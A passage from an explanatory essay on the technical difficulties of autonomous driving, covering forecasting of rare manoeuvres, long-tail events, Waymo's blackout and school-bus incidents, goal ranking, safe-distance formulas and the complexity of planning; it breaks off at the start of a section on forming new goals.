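If the cyclist turns left and the predicted left turn ends one metre from the cyclist's actual final position, the final error is one metre, even though the network assigned that path a probability of only 0.05. A stricter version of the score adds a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability assigned to the best path. Here the penalty is 0.95², or about 0.90, so the score worsens from 1.00 to 1.90.

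Averaging can hide a complete failure on rare manoeuvres. Suppose 1 per cent of the cyclists in a test turn left. Network A has a final error of 1 metre for every cyclist. Network B has a final error of 0.85 metres for the 99 per cent who don't turn left, but it never predicts a left turn, and its error is 12 metres when a cyclist makes one. B's average error is 0.96 metres, which is lower than A's.

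Forecasts for individual road users can also be reasonable on their own but unrealistic in combination. If two drivers at a merge are equally likely to go first, and the software treats them as independent, it will give a 25 per cent chance to both going at once and another 25 per cent to both waiting. In reality, one of them nearly always gives way. Many newer networks therefore forecast road users together. This is still complicated, because what other people do depends partly on the car's own plan. A pedestrian at the kerb, for example, may cross because the car slows down.

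Park, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction*, found that forecasting networks still perform poorly on behaviour that is rare in their training data. Their method finds the rare cases on which a network fails, then uses a second, generative network to produce variations that keep the unusual behaviour but obey the traffic rules. The forecasting network trains on these variations as well. On public data sets, this improved forecasts of both rare and common cases. Since the researchers did not change the structure of the forecasting networks, the weakness seems to have come largely from a shortage of examples.

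### The long tail

Besides unusual moves by ordinary road users, autonomous vehicles have to deal with mattresses in the fast lane, loose horses, and police officers who wave traffic onto the wrong side of the road. A few kinds of situation make up nearly all driving, while a very long list of other kinds hardly ever occur. Engineers call these rare kinds the *long tail*.

There are so many types of unusual event that meeting one of them is quite common, even if each type is rare. Suppose there are 10,000 types and each occurs once in 100 million miles on average. Some unusual event then occurs about every 10,000 miles, which many Americans drive in a year. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, claimed more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At these assumed rates, its cars would have met about 10,000 unusual events over 100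 million miles. But each type would have had a 37 per cent chance of never occurring, so about 3,700 types would still be missing from the company's logs.

Nobody knows how many types there really are, but there is a way to estimate how much of the tail is missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during their wartime work on codebreaking. Suppose a company has logged N = 10,000 unusual events, and N₁ = 400 of them are of types that appear only once in the log. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is

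N₁ / N = 400 / 10,000 = 4 per cent

To see why, we can remove one event from the log at random and treat it as the next event. Its type will be missing from the rest of the log only if the event was the only one of its type. This is true of 400 events in 10,000, so a fleet that logs 100 unusual events a day should expect about four new types tomorrow.

The formula works in the imaginary world. After 100 million miles, about 3,700 of the 10,000 logged events would be the only ones of their type, which gives an estimate of 37 per cent. About 3,700 types would still be missing from the log, and they would account for 37 per cent of future events, as estimated. By 300 million miles, the figure would fall to 5 per cent.

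The chance falls that rapidly only if all the types are equally rare, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that frequency falls with the square of a type's rank, so that the tenth most common type is a hundred times rarer than the most common. The chance of meeting a new type then shrinks only with the square root of the number of events logged. To cut it from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent, the company would need a million logged events instead of 10,000.

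The estimate also assumes that future driving will resemble the driving in the log, which fails when a company expands into new places. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was putting more cars into 15 American cities and that the cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for. The estimate also depends on what engineers count as a type. A loose horse is nothing new if "animal on the road" is one type, but if every species is its own type, the log has more types that appear only once and the estimate goes up. The formula also ignores danger, so it treats a man in a dinosaur costume, whom the car can handle like any other pedestrian, the same as a collapsed bridge.

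### The curse of rarity

Rare events cause trouble even when engineers know what type to expect. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* that safety-critical events are so infrequent that ordinary driving data contain very little information about them. The events also differ in many ways at once, including speed, road layout, weather and the behaviour of everyone nearby, so a few examples cover only a tiny part of what could happen.

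A neural network learns by adjusting its internal weights slightly after each batch of examples. Suppose one recorded moment in a million comes just before a near-collision, and each batch holds 1,000 moments. Then 999 batches in 1,000 contain nothing about near-collisions. In the remaining batch, only one of the 1,000 moments that determine the adjustment is relevant.

Failure rates in rare events are also hard to measure. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so engineers who want to know the network's failure rate in near-collisions to within about 10 per cent may need 100 or more examples, which means recording 100 million moments. If near-collisions become ten times rarer, they need to record a billion. As a system improves, it therefore produces fewer of the failures it could learn from.

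Engineers can show the network the same 100 near-collisions repeatedly, but it may memorise them. Oversampling also distorts the base rate, as it did for the pedestrian detector, so the network may brake for no reason on an ordinary road.

The most direct reply is that large fleets collect more data. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a family of networks on 500,000 hours of driving and found that performance improved as a power law with the amount of computation. Under a power law, however, each further gain of the same size requires more computation than the last. The overall trend also need not hold for rare manoeuvres, for the same reason that network B could perform better on average.

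When one car runs into trouble, a fleet operator can also send a fix to every car, which is impossible with human drivers. Waymo's experience in 2026 suggests that such fixes are not always enough. In May it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and updated the software after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, but another later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November it paused its San Francisco service during heavy rain after several cars blocked intersections (Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes all three episodes). Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, writes that Waymo also took its cars off freeways in May because they kept driving into closed construction zones, and that three later entered another closure on U.S. 101 despite a fix.

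Hatlestad campaigns against robotaxi expansion, and a handful of incidents does not give a failure rate for a fleet that, by her figures, drove 121 million miles in California over 18 months. But floods and roadworks, though familiar hazards, seem to take so many forms that a fix for those already seen does not cover the next one. In San Francisco, the cars may have become too cautious around water, the opposite of the error in San Antonio. Waymo had not explained the San Francisco episode when Engadget published its report.

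Another approach is to generate the missing examples, as Park and colleagues did for rare manoeuvres. A generator trained on recorded traffic should be good at varying the rare events in those recordings, but it is less clear whether it can produce rare events that the recordings lack. Making simulated rare events realistic is also a problem.

I think the most interesting way to handle rare events, and the hardest to assess, is to use knowledge from outside driving. Someone who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still knows that sofas are heavy and don't move by themselves. Vision-language models have learned some of this general knowledge from very large collections of images and text. To test such models, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, collected 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in total, of situations that occur with a frequency below 0.03 per cent in everyday driving.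 Human raters judged possible paths for the car.

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) trained an off-the-shelf vision-language model of 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on ordinary and unusual driving, then refined it with a small set of human ratings. It won that year's competition on the data set, so a general model can do well with few examples of rare events. The result does not show how much of this success came from general knowledge and how much from the driving data. The test also uses recordings, which continue in the same way whatever path the model proposes, so the model never faces the consequences of a bad choice.

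### One event, a whole fleet

The rare events discussed so far affect one car at a time. If each of 829 cars independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck at a given moment, the chance of ten or more being stuck at once would be about 1 in 50 million. That calculation does not hold if the cars get stuck for the same reason, just as a second sensor adds little if it makes the same errors as the first.

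In July 2023, a drone show in Melbourne lost 427 of its 500 drones when the wind exceeded the limit they could handle, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. Drones in such shows fly choreographed routes, so they are closer to automation than to autonomy, but an autonomous fleet of identical drones would also have shared a single wind limit.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco exposed a shared weakness in Waymo's robotaxis. A fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. In some cases, though, a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before proceeding.

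In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said that some traffic signals were out by noon but its cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at their junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. At 5.46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire on Grant Avenue. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* counts five such messages from him in three hours. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

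Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)), but it released figures three weeks later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The commission defines a stoppage as two minutes or more during which a car can't proceed without outside help, and Waymo's cars had 1,593 of them. In over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people retrieved it.

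*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches the filing. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis does not match, probably because it counts stops as cars. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but dividing the stops by the crossings would not give a failure rate, because some stops had other causes, such as a congested merge. At a hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

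According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The head of the emergency department told the hearing that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold (reported by The Voice of San Francisco). The full effect is unknown, and SFMTA, the city's transport agency, acknowledges in its filing that San Francisco's records cannot give a comprehensive view.

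Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but it has not disclosed how many cars each one covers. A service like this can cope for hours and then fail quickly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 assistants are on duty and each handles one request a minute. At 10 requests a minute, almost no cars wait. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an assistant. The waiting cars block the road, which can cause other cars to get stuck and ask for help.

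Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful, but the software contained the rule to request confirmation and wait, which works only while few cars send requests at the same time. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages, but its fleet then outgrew them. An individual car was unlikely to detect the problem because, as Sifakis points out, each agent models only the neighbourhood it can observe, and a car at one dark junction could not observe the queue of requests from all the others.

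Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make companies maintain backup for catastrophic failures. Such backup would help in many kinds of emergencies, but companies would have to pay staff who are almost always idle.

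The technical changes Waymo described reduce the number of requests instead. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark traffic lights surge, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager explains that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights. That should prevent the same queue from forming, but it also removes a human check at many junctions at once. The blackout notice also has to reach the cars, which could be difficult in a disaster. The December outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

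A fix for blackouts does not help with other events that affect many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

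## Why is it hard to choose goals and plan for them?

Once an agent has a picture of its surroundings and some forecasts, it has to choose its goals and plan for them. Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a double-parked van on a two-way street with a solid line down the middle. Five of its goals matter here, and its designers have given each a weight for importance:

- avoid a collision (100)
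- let an ambulance through (50)
- stay on its own side of the solid line (20)
- get past the van (10)
- give the passengers a smooth ride (3)

A set of goals is *compatible* if some course of action achieves all of them. The best choice is the compatible set with the highest total weight, and it depends on the scene.

| Scene | Conflicts | Best set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ambulance approaches in the oncoming lane | Passing the van conflicts with the line and with the ambulance | Everything except passing the van | 173 |
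| The ambulance is stuck behind the car | The line conflicts with passing the van and with the ambulance | Everything except the line | 163 |
| The ambulance is behind, and a cyclist fills the oncoming lane | As in the row above; passing the van and clearing the way for the ambulance also risk a collision | No collision, the line, a smooth ride | 123 |

Mathematicians call this the *weighted independent set* problem. Each goal is a dot, a line joins any two goals that conflict, and the task is to find the heaviest set of dots with no lines between them. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case without the running time growing exponentially with the number of dots. Trying every set takes 32 checks for five goals and about a million for twenty. For sixty goals, a computer that checked a billion sets a second would need 36 years.

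Sifakis and Harel call the sets that goal management has to compute "maximal". Strictly, a set of compatible goals is maximal if no other goal can be added to it. An agent can easily find such a set by going through its goals from most to least important and keeping each one that is compatible with those already kept. But this method can miss the set with the greatest total weight. If a goal of weight 10 conflicts with three compatible goals of weight 6 each, the agent keeps the first goal and gives up three with a total weight of 18. The hard problem is therefore finding the best set when several minor goals can together outweigh a major one.

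A car can choose among its goals quickly even though the problem is NP-hard, because few goals matter at any one moment. Ten goals give 1,024 sets, which a processor can check in far less than a tenth of a second. But the calculation needs a list of which goals conflict, and that list changes with the scene. The car's goals and weights are the same in all three rows of the table, but the car gives up a different goal each time. To know that two goals conflict, the car has to establish that no course of action achieves both, which is itself a planning problem.

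Checking pairs of goals for conflicts is not enough either, because three goals can conflict even when any two are compatible. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist in a narrow lane, and its goals are to hold its speed, stay in its lane and leave the cyclist plenty of room. It can achieve any two of these by slowing down to follow, squeezing past, or crossing the line, but it can't achieve all three. A diagram that records only conflicts between pairs would not show this problem.

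### Ranking the rules

Developers also need a way to set the weights. Harel and Marron (2021), in *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems*, say it is extremely difficult to specify the balance between competing goals because circumstances vary so much. They doubt that the people responsible for a system can prescribe in advance what it should do in each case.

Sifakis's 2026 architecture divides this job between *norms*, which state which actions are permitted, required or prohibited, and a *value system*, which weighs costs, benefits and risks. An agent can break a norm, unlike a physical constraint, but may be sanctioned for it. A concrete barrier in the middle of the road would stop the agent from crossing to pass the van, whereas with a painted line the agent has to judge whether crossing is worth the possible sanction.

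One way to avoid choosing weights is to rank the rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for doing this that was used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule in a *rulebook* scores a possible outcome by how badly it violates the rule, such as by the number of metres driven on the wrong side of the line. The rulebook puts the rules in order of priority. Outcome X is at least as good as outcome Y if, for every rule on which X does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which X does better.

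Suppose the rulebook ranks avoiding delay to an ambulance first, staying behind the line second, and avoiding delay to the passengers third. With an ambulance behind it, the car compares two plans. Waiting delays the ambulance by 40 seconds, and overtaking delays it by 5 seconds but puts the car over the line for 25 metres. The car overtakes because that delays the ambulance less, and the ambulance rule ranks above the line rule.

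Without the ambulance, waiting ranks first because it breaks no rule about the line. It still ranks first if the van stays for an hour, because under a strict ranking no amount of delay can outweigh driving a single metre over the line. Most human drivers would check that the road was clear and go round. Designers can copy them by adding an exception for blocked lanes, but then they have to define "blocked" in a way that excludes a van waiting at a red light, which is also stationary.

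Weights have the opposite weakness. If every minute of waiting adds a penalty, a long enough wait will justify crossing the line, but it could also justify something much worse, unless the designers limit what a delay can justify.

Censi and colleagues rank the rules in a rulebook using a *pre-order*, which lets designers leave two rules, such as comfort and noise, unranked relative to each other. Designers then don't have to invent a ranking where they have none, and a company can add local rules later without changing existing priorities. But two plans may be incomparable under such an ordering, and the car still has to choose one.

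A strict ranking also has trouble with risk. If the top rule is to minimise the chance of a collision, a car that stays parked beats any car that moves, since driving always carries some risk. The top rule therefore needs a threshold below which a risk does not count as a violation. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed thresholds of this kind in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), gives formulas for safe distances in front and to the side, and adds rules on right of way and on places where the view is limited. For a car that follows another, the minimum safe distance is

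d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes time ρ to respond, during which it might still be accelerating at rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it responds, the third is its stopping distance, and the last is the stopping distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

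For two cars at 50 kilometres an hour, with a response time of half a second and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the formula gives about 23 metres. If both cars stay within these limits, the rear one can't hit the front one, however suddenly the driver ahead brakes.

The guarantee depends on the values the designers assume. If they assume that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance falls to about 14 metres, but the car may not be able to brake that hard on a wet road. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry and halts almost instantly, it exceeds the limit B, and the rear car would have needed about 35 metres. Other drivers are also more likely to move into a large gap, and the car then has to drop back again. RSS also does not rank the car's other goals. It can be used to calculate how much room the car behind the van needs to overtake, but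 not to decide whether the car should cross the solid line.

### The school buses

American law is much clearer about school buses than about double-parked vans. When a bus stops to load or unload children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers have to stop and stay stopped. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly failed to do so in Austin and Atlanta during the 2025–26 school year.

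NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car with no one at the wheel drove around a stopped school bus, passing close to students and the extended stop arm. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car was stopped or stopping for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as possibly impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

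In the van example, the new release of the forecasting software left the car's goals unchanged but made two of them conflict. Waiting for the bus and keeping out of its way had rarely clashed before, so it hardly mattered which had priority. The release exposed a ranking that had probably been wrong for some time. An engineer who tested the new forecasts only for accuracy could easily have missed the wrong ranking.

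Waymo detected the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. The car had slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus, then proceeded before the bus retracted its stop arm. In October, engineers traced the rise in such events to the software change. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they no longer prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. On 2 December, it decided to issue a formal recall. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

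In January 2026, CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that Waymo had received at least four more violations in Austin since the update, out of at least two dozen total. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025, and the August release can't have caused any that happened before it.

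*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives preliminary findings on one incident after the recall. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on the other side of the road. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car had ranked its goals correctly, but it gave up the right one because a person wrongly told it that the rule did not apply.

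Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that the company was confident of outperforming human drivers around school buses, and noted that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Two dozen is far fewer, but there are also far more human drivers. Nobody can say which group passes stopped buses more often without knowing how many each group met.

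On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that period and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

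Waymo's software already had a rule about stopping for school buses. To follow it, the car must recognise that the bus's signals are on, predict correctly what the bus will do, put the rule above its other goals and keep to that decision until the stop arm retracts. The August release caused errors in prediction and prioritisation, while the remote assistant caused an error in recognition, so fixing one problem did not prevent the other.

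The rules can change while a car is waiting, because a police officer directing traffic by hand overrides the traffic lights. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view. The car then had to decide whether the officer's last signal still held or the ordinary rules applied again. Waymo finished updating its software for junctions where police direct traffic on 6 November 2026.

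### Planning as a game

After choosing its goals, the agent needs a plan to reach them. Because other road users also act, the plan has to give the car a response to each thing they might do, rather than a fixed list of actions. Sifakis therefore treats planning as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent picks the *controllable* actions, such as braking, and the environment picks the *uncontrollable* ones, such as an oncoming car appearing.

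The van gives a small example. The car is now in one of six states, and it should reach Target without ever entering Bad.

| State | What the car can do | What may happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting: behind the van, no clear road in view | Edge out to look (to Ready), or pull out without looking (to Gambling) | Nothing new |
| Ready: edged out, clear road in view | Overtake (to Passing) | An oncoming car appears (to Waiting) |
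| Passing: beside the van, with enough clear road to finish | Finish (to Target) | Nothing that matters |
| Gambling: beside the van, road ahead unseen | Finish (to Target) | An oncoming car appears (to Bad) |
| Target: past the van, back in its own lane | – | – |
| Bad: collision | – | – |

In his 2018 paper Sifakis describes what a plan must look like. It is a part of the graph that leaves out Bad, that no uncontrollable action can lead out of, and in which the agent can still reach Target through its own actions. A program can find it by elimination:

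1. Remove Bad.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable action leads to a removed state. This eliminates Gambling.
3. Repeat the previous step until nothing more drops out. Here, Waiting, Ready, Passing and Target remain.
4. Forbid any action that leads to a removed state, so the car may not pull out without looking.
5. Check that the agent can still reach Target. It can, by going from Waiting to Ready to Passing to Target.

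The forbidden route through Gambling is shorter and would usually succeed. The method rejects it because an invariant goal, such as not colliding, must hold whatever the environment does. The transient goal of getting past the van has a weaker guarantee. If oncoming cars keep appearing, the agent will move back and forth between Waiting and Ready and never pass. Its plan keeps it safe and keeps Target reachable, which is all Sifakis requires.

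Sometimes no plan exists. Suppose fog could hide the road at any moment while the car is passing the van. An uncontrollable action would then lead from Passing to Gambling. The program would remove Gambling in its first round and Passing in its second, which would make Target unreachable. The car would have to stay behind the van until the risk of fog was gone or someone changed the car's goals.

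### How fast the possibilities multiply

The elimination method is quick on six states, but a real street has far too many states to list. If each of ten road users could be in any of 100 positions at any of 10 speeds, there would be 10³⁰ combinations. A planner therefore explores outwards from the present state, building a tree of possible futures.

The tree of possible outcomes also grows fast. Suppose the car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and each of four neighbours can do the same. One step then has 3 × 3⁴ = 243 possible outcomes. Five steps of one second each have 243⁵, or about 850 billion. A computer that examined a billion of them a second would take 14 minutes to plan the next five seconds.

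Much of the skill in building a planner is in cutting this tree. If the software establishes that two of the four neighbours are irrelevant, the five-second total drops from 850 billion to about 14 million. Sifakis lists other ways to cut it, including plan skeletons that engineers work out in advance and a limit on how far ahead the planner searches. Another technique, Monte Carlo tree search, samples some branches and spends more effort on the promising ones. Sifakis notes that it works well in games such as Go, where the rules are fully known, but that road users, unlike Go players, don't take turns.

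A planning horizon that is too short can be dangerous. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car needs about 21 metres to stop even if it brakes hard. If its planner plans only one second ahead, or 14 metres, it may classify a path as safe when a collision is already unavoidable. Designers can guard against this by having the planner accept only plans that end in a state from which the car can still stop safely. For a simple goal such as avoiding harmful states, this kind of search may be all the planning the car needs.

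### What the hardness results prove

The six-state example assumes that the car can always identify its current state, but usually it can only estimate probabilities. For example, it may estimate a 90 per cent chance that the oncoming lane is clear. It also has to plan for what it might observe next as well as for what might happen. Computer scientists model this problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, and have proved how hard POMDPs are to solve.

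Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that if an agent can observe the state, the time needed to find the best plan grows only moderately with the number of states and steps. If it can't, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems and, most researchers believe, harder.

Planning is hard partly because there are so many possible plans. Suppose an agent has three actions and receives one of two observations after each. A five-step plan must specify an action for every possible sequence of earlier observations, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 of these. That makes 3³¹ different plans, or about 600 trillion. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that if there is no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists that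 does better than a given standard.

Planning is harder with several agents, even if they share the same goal, because each agent has to choose its actions without knowing what the others have seen. Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that the problem is NEXP-complete with two or more agents, each with its own observations. It is proven, not just widely believed, that any algorithm for a NEXP-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case.

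Sifakis and Harel give an example of how sensible agents can fail together. Four cars arrive at a four-way stop at the same time. If each strictly follows the rule of yielding to the car on its right, all four wait forever. Human drivers resolve this by waving or creeping forward.

These proofs are less relevant to driving than they seem, because they concern the difficulty of finding the best plan in the worst cases of a general problem as it grows. A car only needs a plan that is safe and reasonably good. Roads are also designed to make planning easier, with lanes, kerbs and traffic lights that exist largely to limit what road users might do. The car can make the problem easier still by slowing down, which gives it more time to observe and shortens its stopping distance. The player of an abstract game may not have that option.

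The hardness results rule out any fast method that is guaranteed to find the best plan in every situation. Practical planners therefore use approximations, and engineers have to check separately whether those approximations are good enough.

### Rules or learning?

Sifakis considers planning the critical weakness of AI agents. He accepts that machine learning works for perception but thinks it is unsuitable for decisions that must respond to a changing environment, especially when safety is at stake. Simulated driving tests partly support his claim.

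nuPlan, a widely used test from the robotaxi company Motional, draws its scenes from recorded traffic and can score a planner in two ways. In an *open-loop* test, the score depends on how closely the planner's proposed path matches what the human driver did. In a *closed-loop* test, the simulator moves the car along the proposed path and the planner then proposes another, so its earlier choices affect the situations it faces later. Some goals matter more than others in the closed-loop score, which runs from 0 to 100. An at-fault collision can reduce the score for a scene to zero, whereas discomfort only takes off some points.

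In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Daniel Dauner and colleagues found that a planner can do well in closed-loop tests and badly in open-loop ones, or the reverse, which suggests that predicting what a person would do is a different skill from driving. Their rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, generates 15 candidate paths along its lane by combining five speeds with three sideways positions. It simulates each path, assuming that everyone else keeps moving as they are, and picks the one with the best score. PDM-Closed scored 92 or 93 in closed-loop tests, well ahead of the learned planners in the comparison, but only 42 in the open-loop test. A small neural network that the researchers trained to imitate human paths scored 86 in the open-loop test but little more than 50 in the closed-loop tests.

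Learned planners have since caught up on this test. *CaRL* (2025), by Bernhard Jaeger and colleagues, describes one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions in a simulator and adjusts to earn more reward. The reward is mostly for completing the route, and infractions either reduce it or end the attempt. The planner scored about 91 in closed-loop tests, both when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and when they reacted to the car. This is close enough to PDM-Closed's score to undermine any general claim that machine learning can't handle reactive planning.

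The remaining objection is that reinforcement learning maximises the average reward and, as Sifakis points out, a high average does not ensure that the agent never breaks a constraint. Suppose a network gains 1 point for each minute it saves and loses 10,000 for a crash. If a manoeuvre saves a minute and causes a crash once in a million attempts, the average penalty is only 0.01 points against the 1 point gained, so the network will learn to take the risk. With a larger penalty it will take fewer risks, but it will still accept a chance of crashing when the average penalty is smaller than the gain.

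Guarantees are easier to justify for rule-based planners, but they are still limited. A proof that a planner will never hit the car in front, such as one based on the safe distance in RSS, holds only within the limits that the designers assumed. PDM-Closed makes the often false assumption that other vehicles will keep moving as they are.

Tests in ordinary traffic also make both kinds of planner look more capable than they are. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), Marcel Hallgarten and colleagues added construction zones, accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians to nuPlan scenes and found that neither rule-based nor learned planners could get through them safely. PDM-Closed fails partly because it considers only a few paths. These are spaced a metre apart sideways, so none would take it round a double-parked van.

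### Why manoeuvres are the hardest goals

Sifakis and Harel call getting round the van a medium-term goal. They consider such manoeuvres harder to achieve than short-term goals, such as keeping a safe distance, or long-term goals, such as completing the trip.

Their reason is that engineers can usually state a short-term goal precisely, as with the formula for the safe distance, and achieve it with established control theory. Long-term goals leave plenty of time, and the car can take another route if one is closed. A manoeuvre has neither advantage. The car has to stay safe throughout and change from one mode of driving to another within a limited time, while depending on people whose behaviour it can't predict.

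Overtaking the van shows how these demands combine. If the car needs 28 metres to get round it and drives at 20 kilometres an hour, it spends about five seconds on the wrong side of the road. In that time an oncoming car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 70 metres. Before pulling out, the car has to detect that nearly 100 metres of road are clear and predict that they will stay clear. That is much further ahead than its sensors need to reach for it to brake for an obstacle.

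The car also has to stick to its decision. The agent reconsiders its goals in every cycle, which means about fifty times in five seconds. If the estimated benefit of overtaking is close to zero, small changes in the sensor data could make the car pull out, drop back and pull out again. Designers can prevent this by making the car continue a manoeuvre unless there is a strong case for abandoning it. But if the case has to be too strong, the car will keep overtaking even when a child steps out in front of the van. Many of the Waymo cars at the school buses had the opposite problem and abandoned the right choice too soon.

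Sifakis and Harel propose three layers of control, one for each time scale. The route planner might specify a left turn at the next junction, the manoeuvre layer would choose a gap in the traffic, and the lowest layer would steer and brake. Engineers could then verify each layer separately. The layers are hard to coordinate because a change of goal in one must stay consistent with the goals of the other two. If the manoeuvre layer calls for acceleration to reach a gap, the lowest layer must still be able to keep the car on its path. The US standards institute NIST developed an architecture of this type, 4D/RCS, but Sifakis and Harel know of no full application beyond modest demonstrations.

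The ranking of time scales seems right for a car that perceives its surroundings correctly. Construction zones, junctions with an officer on duty and stopped school buses all require manoeuvres and have caused recalls. But the claim that short-term goals are manageable depends on an accurate environment model. Braking for a pedestrian is a simple control problem once the car has detected her and correctly predicted her path. If it fails to detect her or predicts the wrong path, established control theory will not make it brake in time.

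## Can a machine form new goals in a situation nobody foresaw?

The car behind the double-parked van could choose from five goals that its designers had written in advance. Sifakis and Harel expect a fully autonomous agent to also be able to adopt goals that nobody gave it, in situations its designers did not foresee. Sifakis calls this the most challenging type of adaptation, because the agent first has to recognise that its knowledge has a gap.

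People use "forming a new goal" for several different abilities, and some of them are routine engineering.

| What changes | Car | Delivery drone | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
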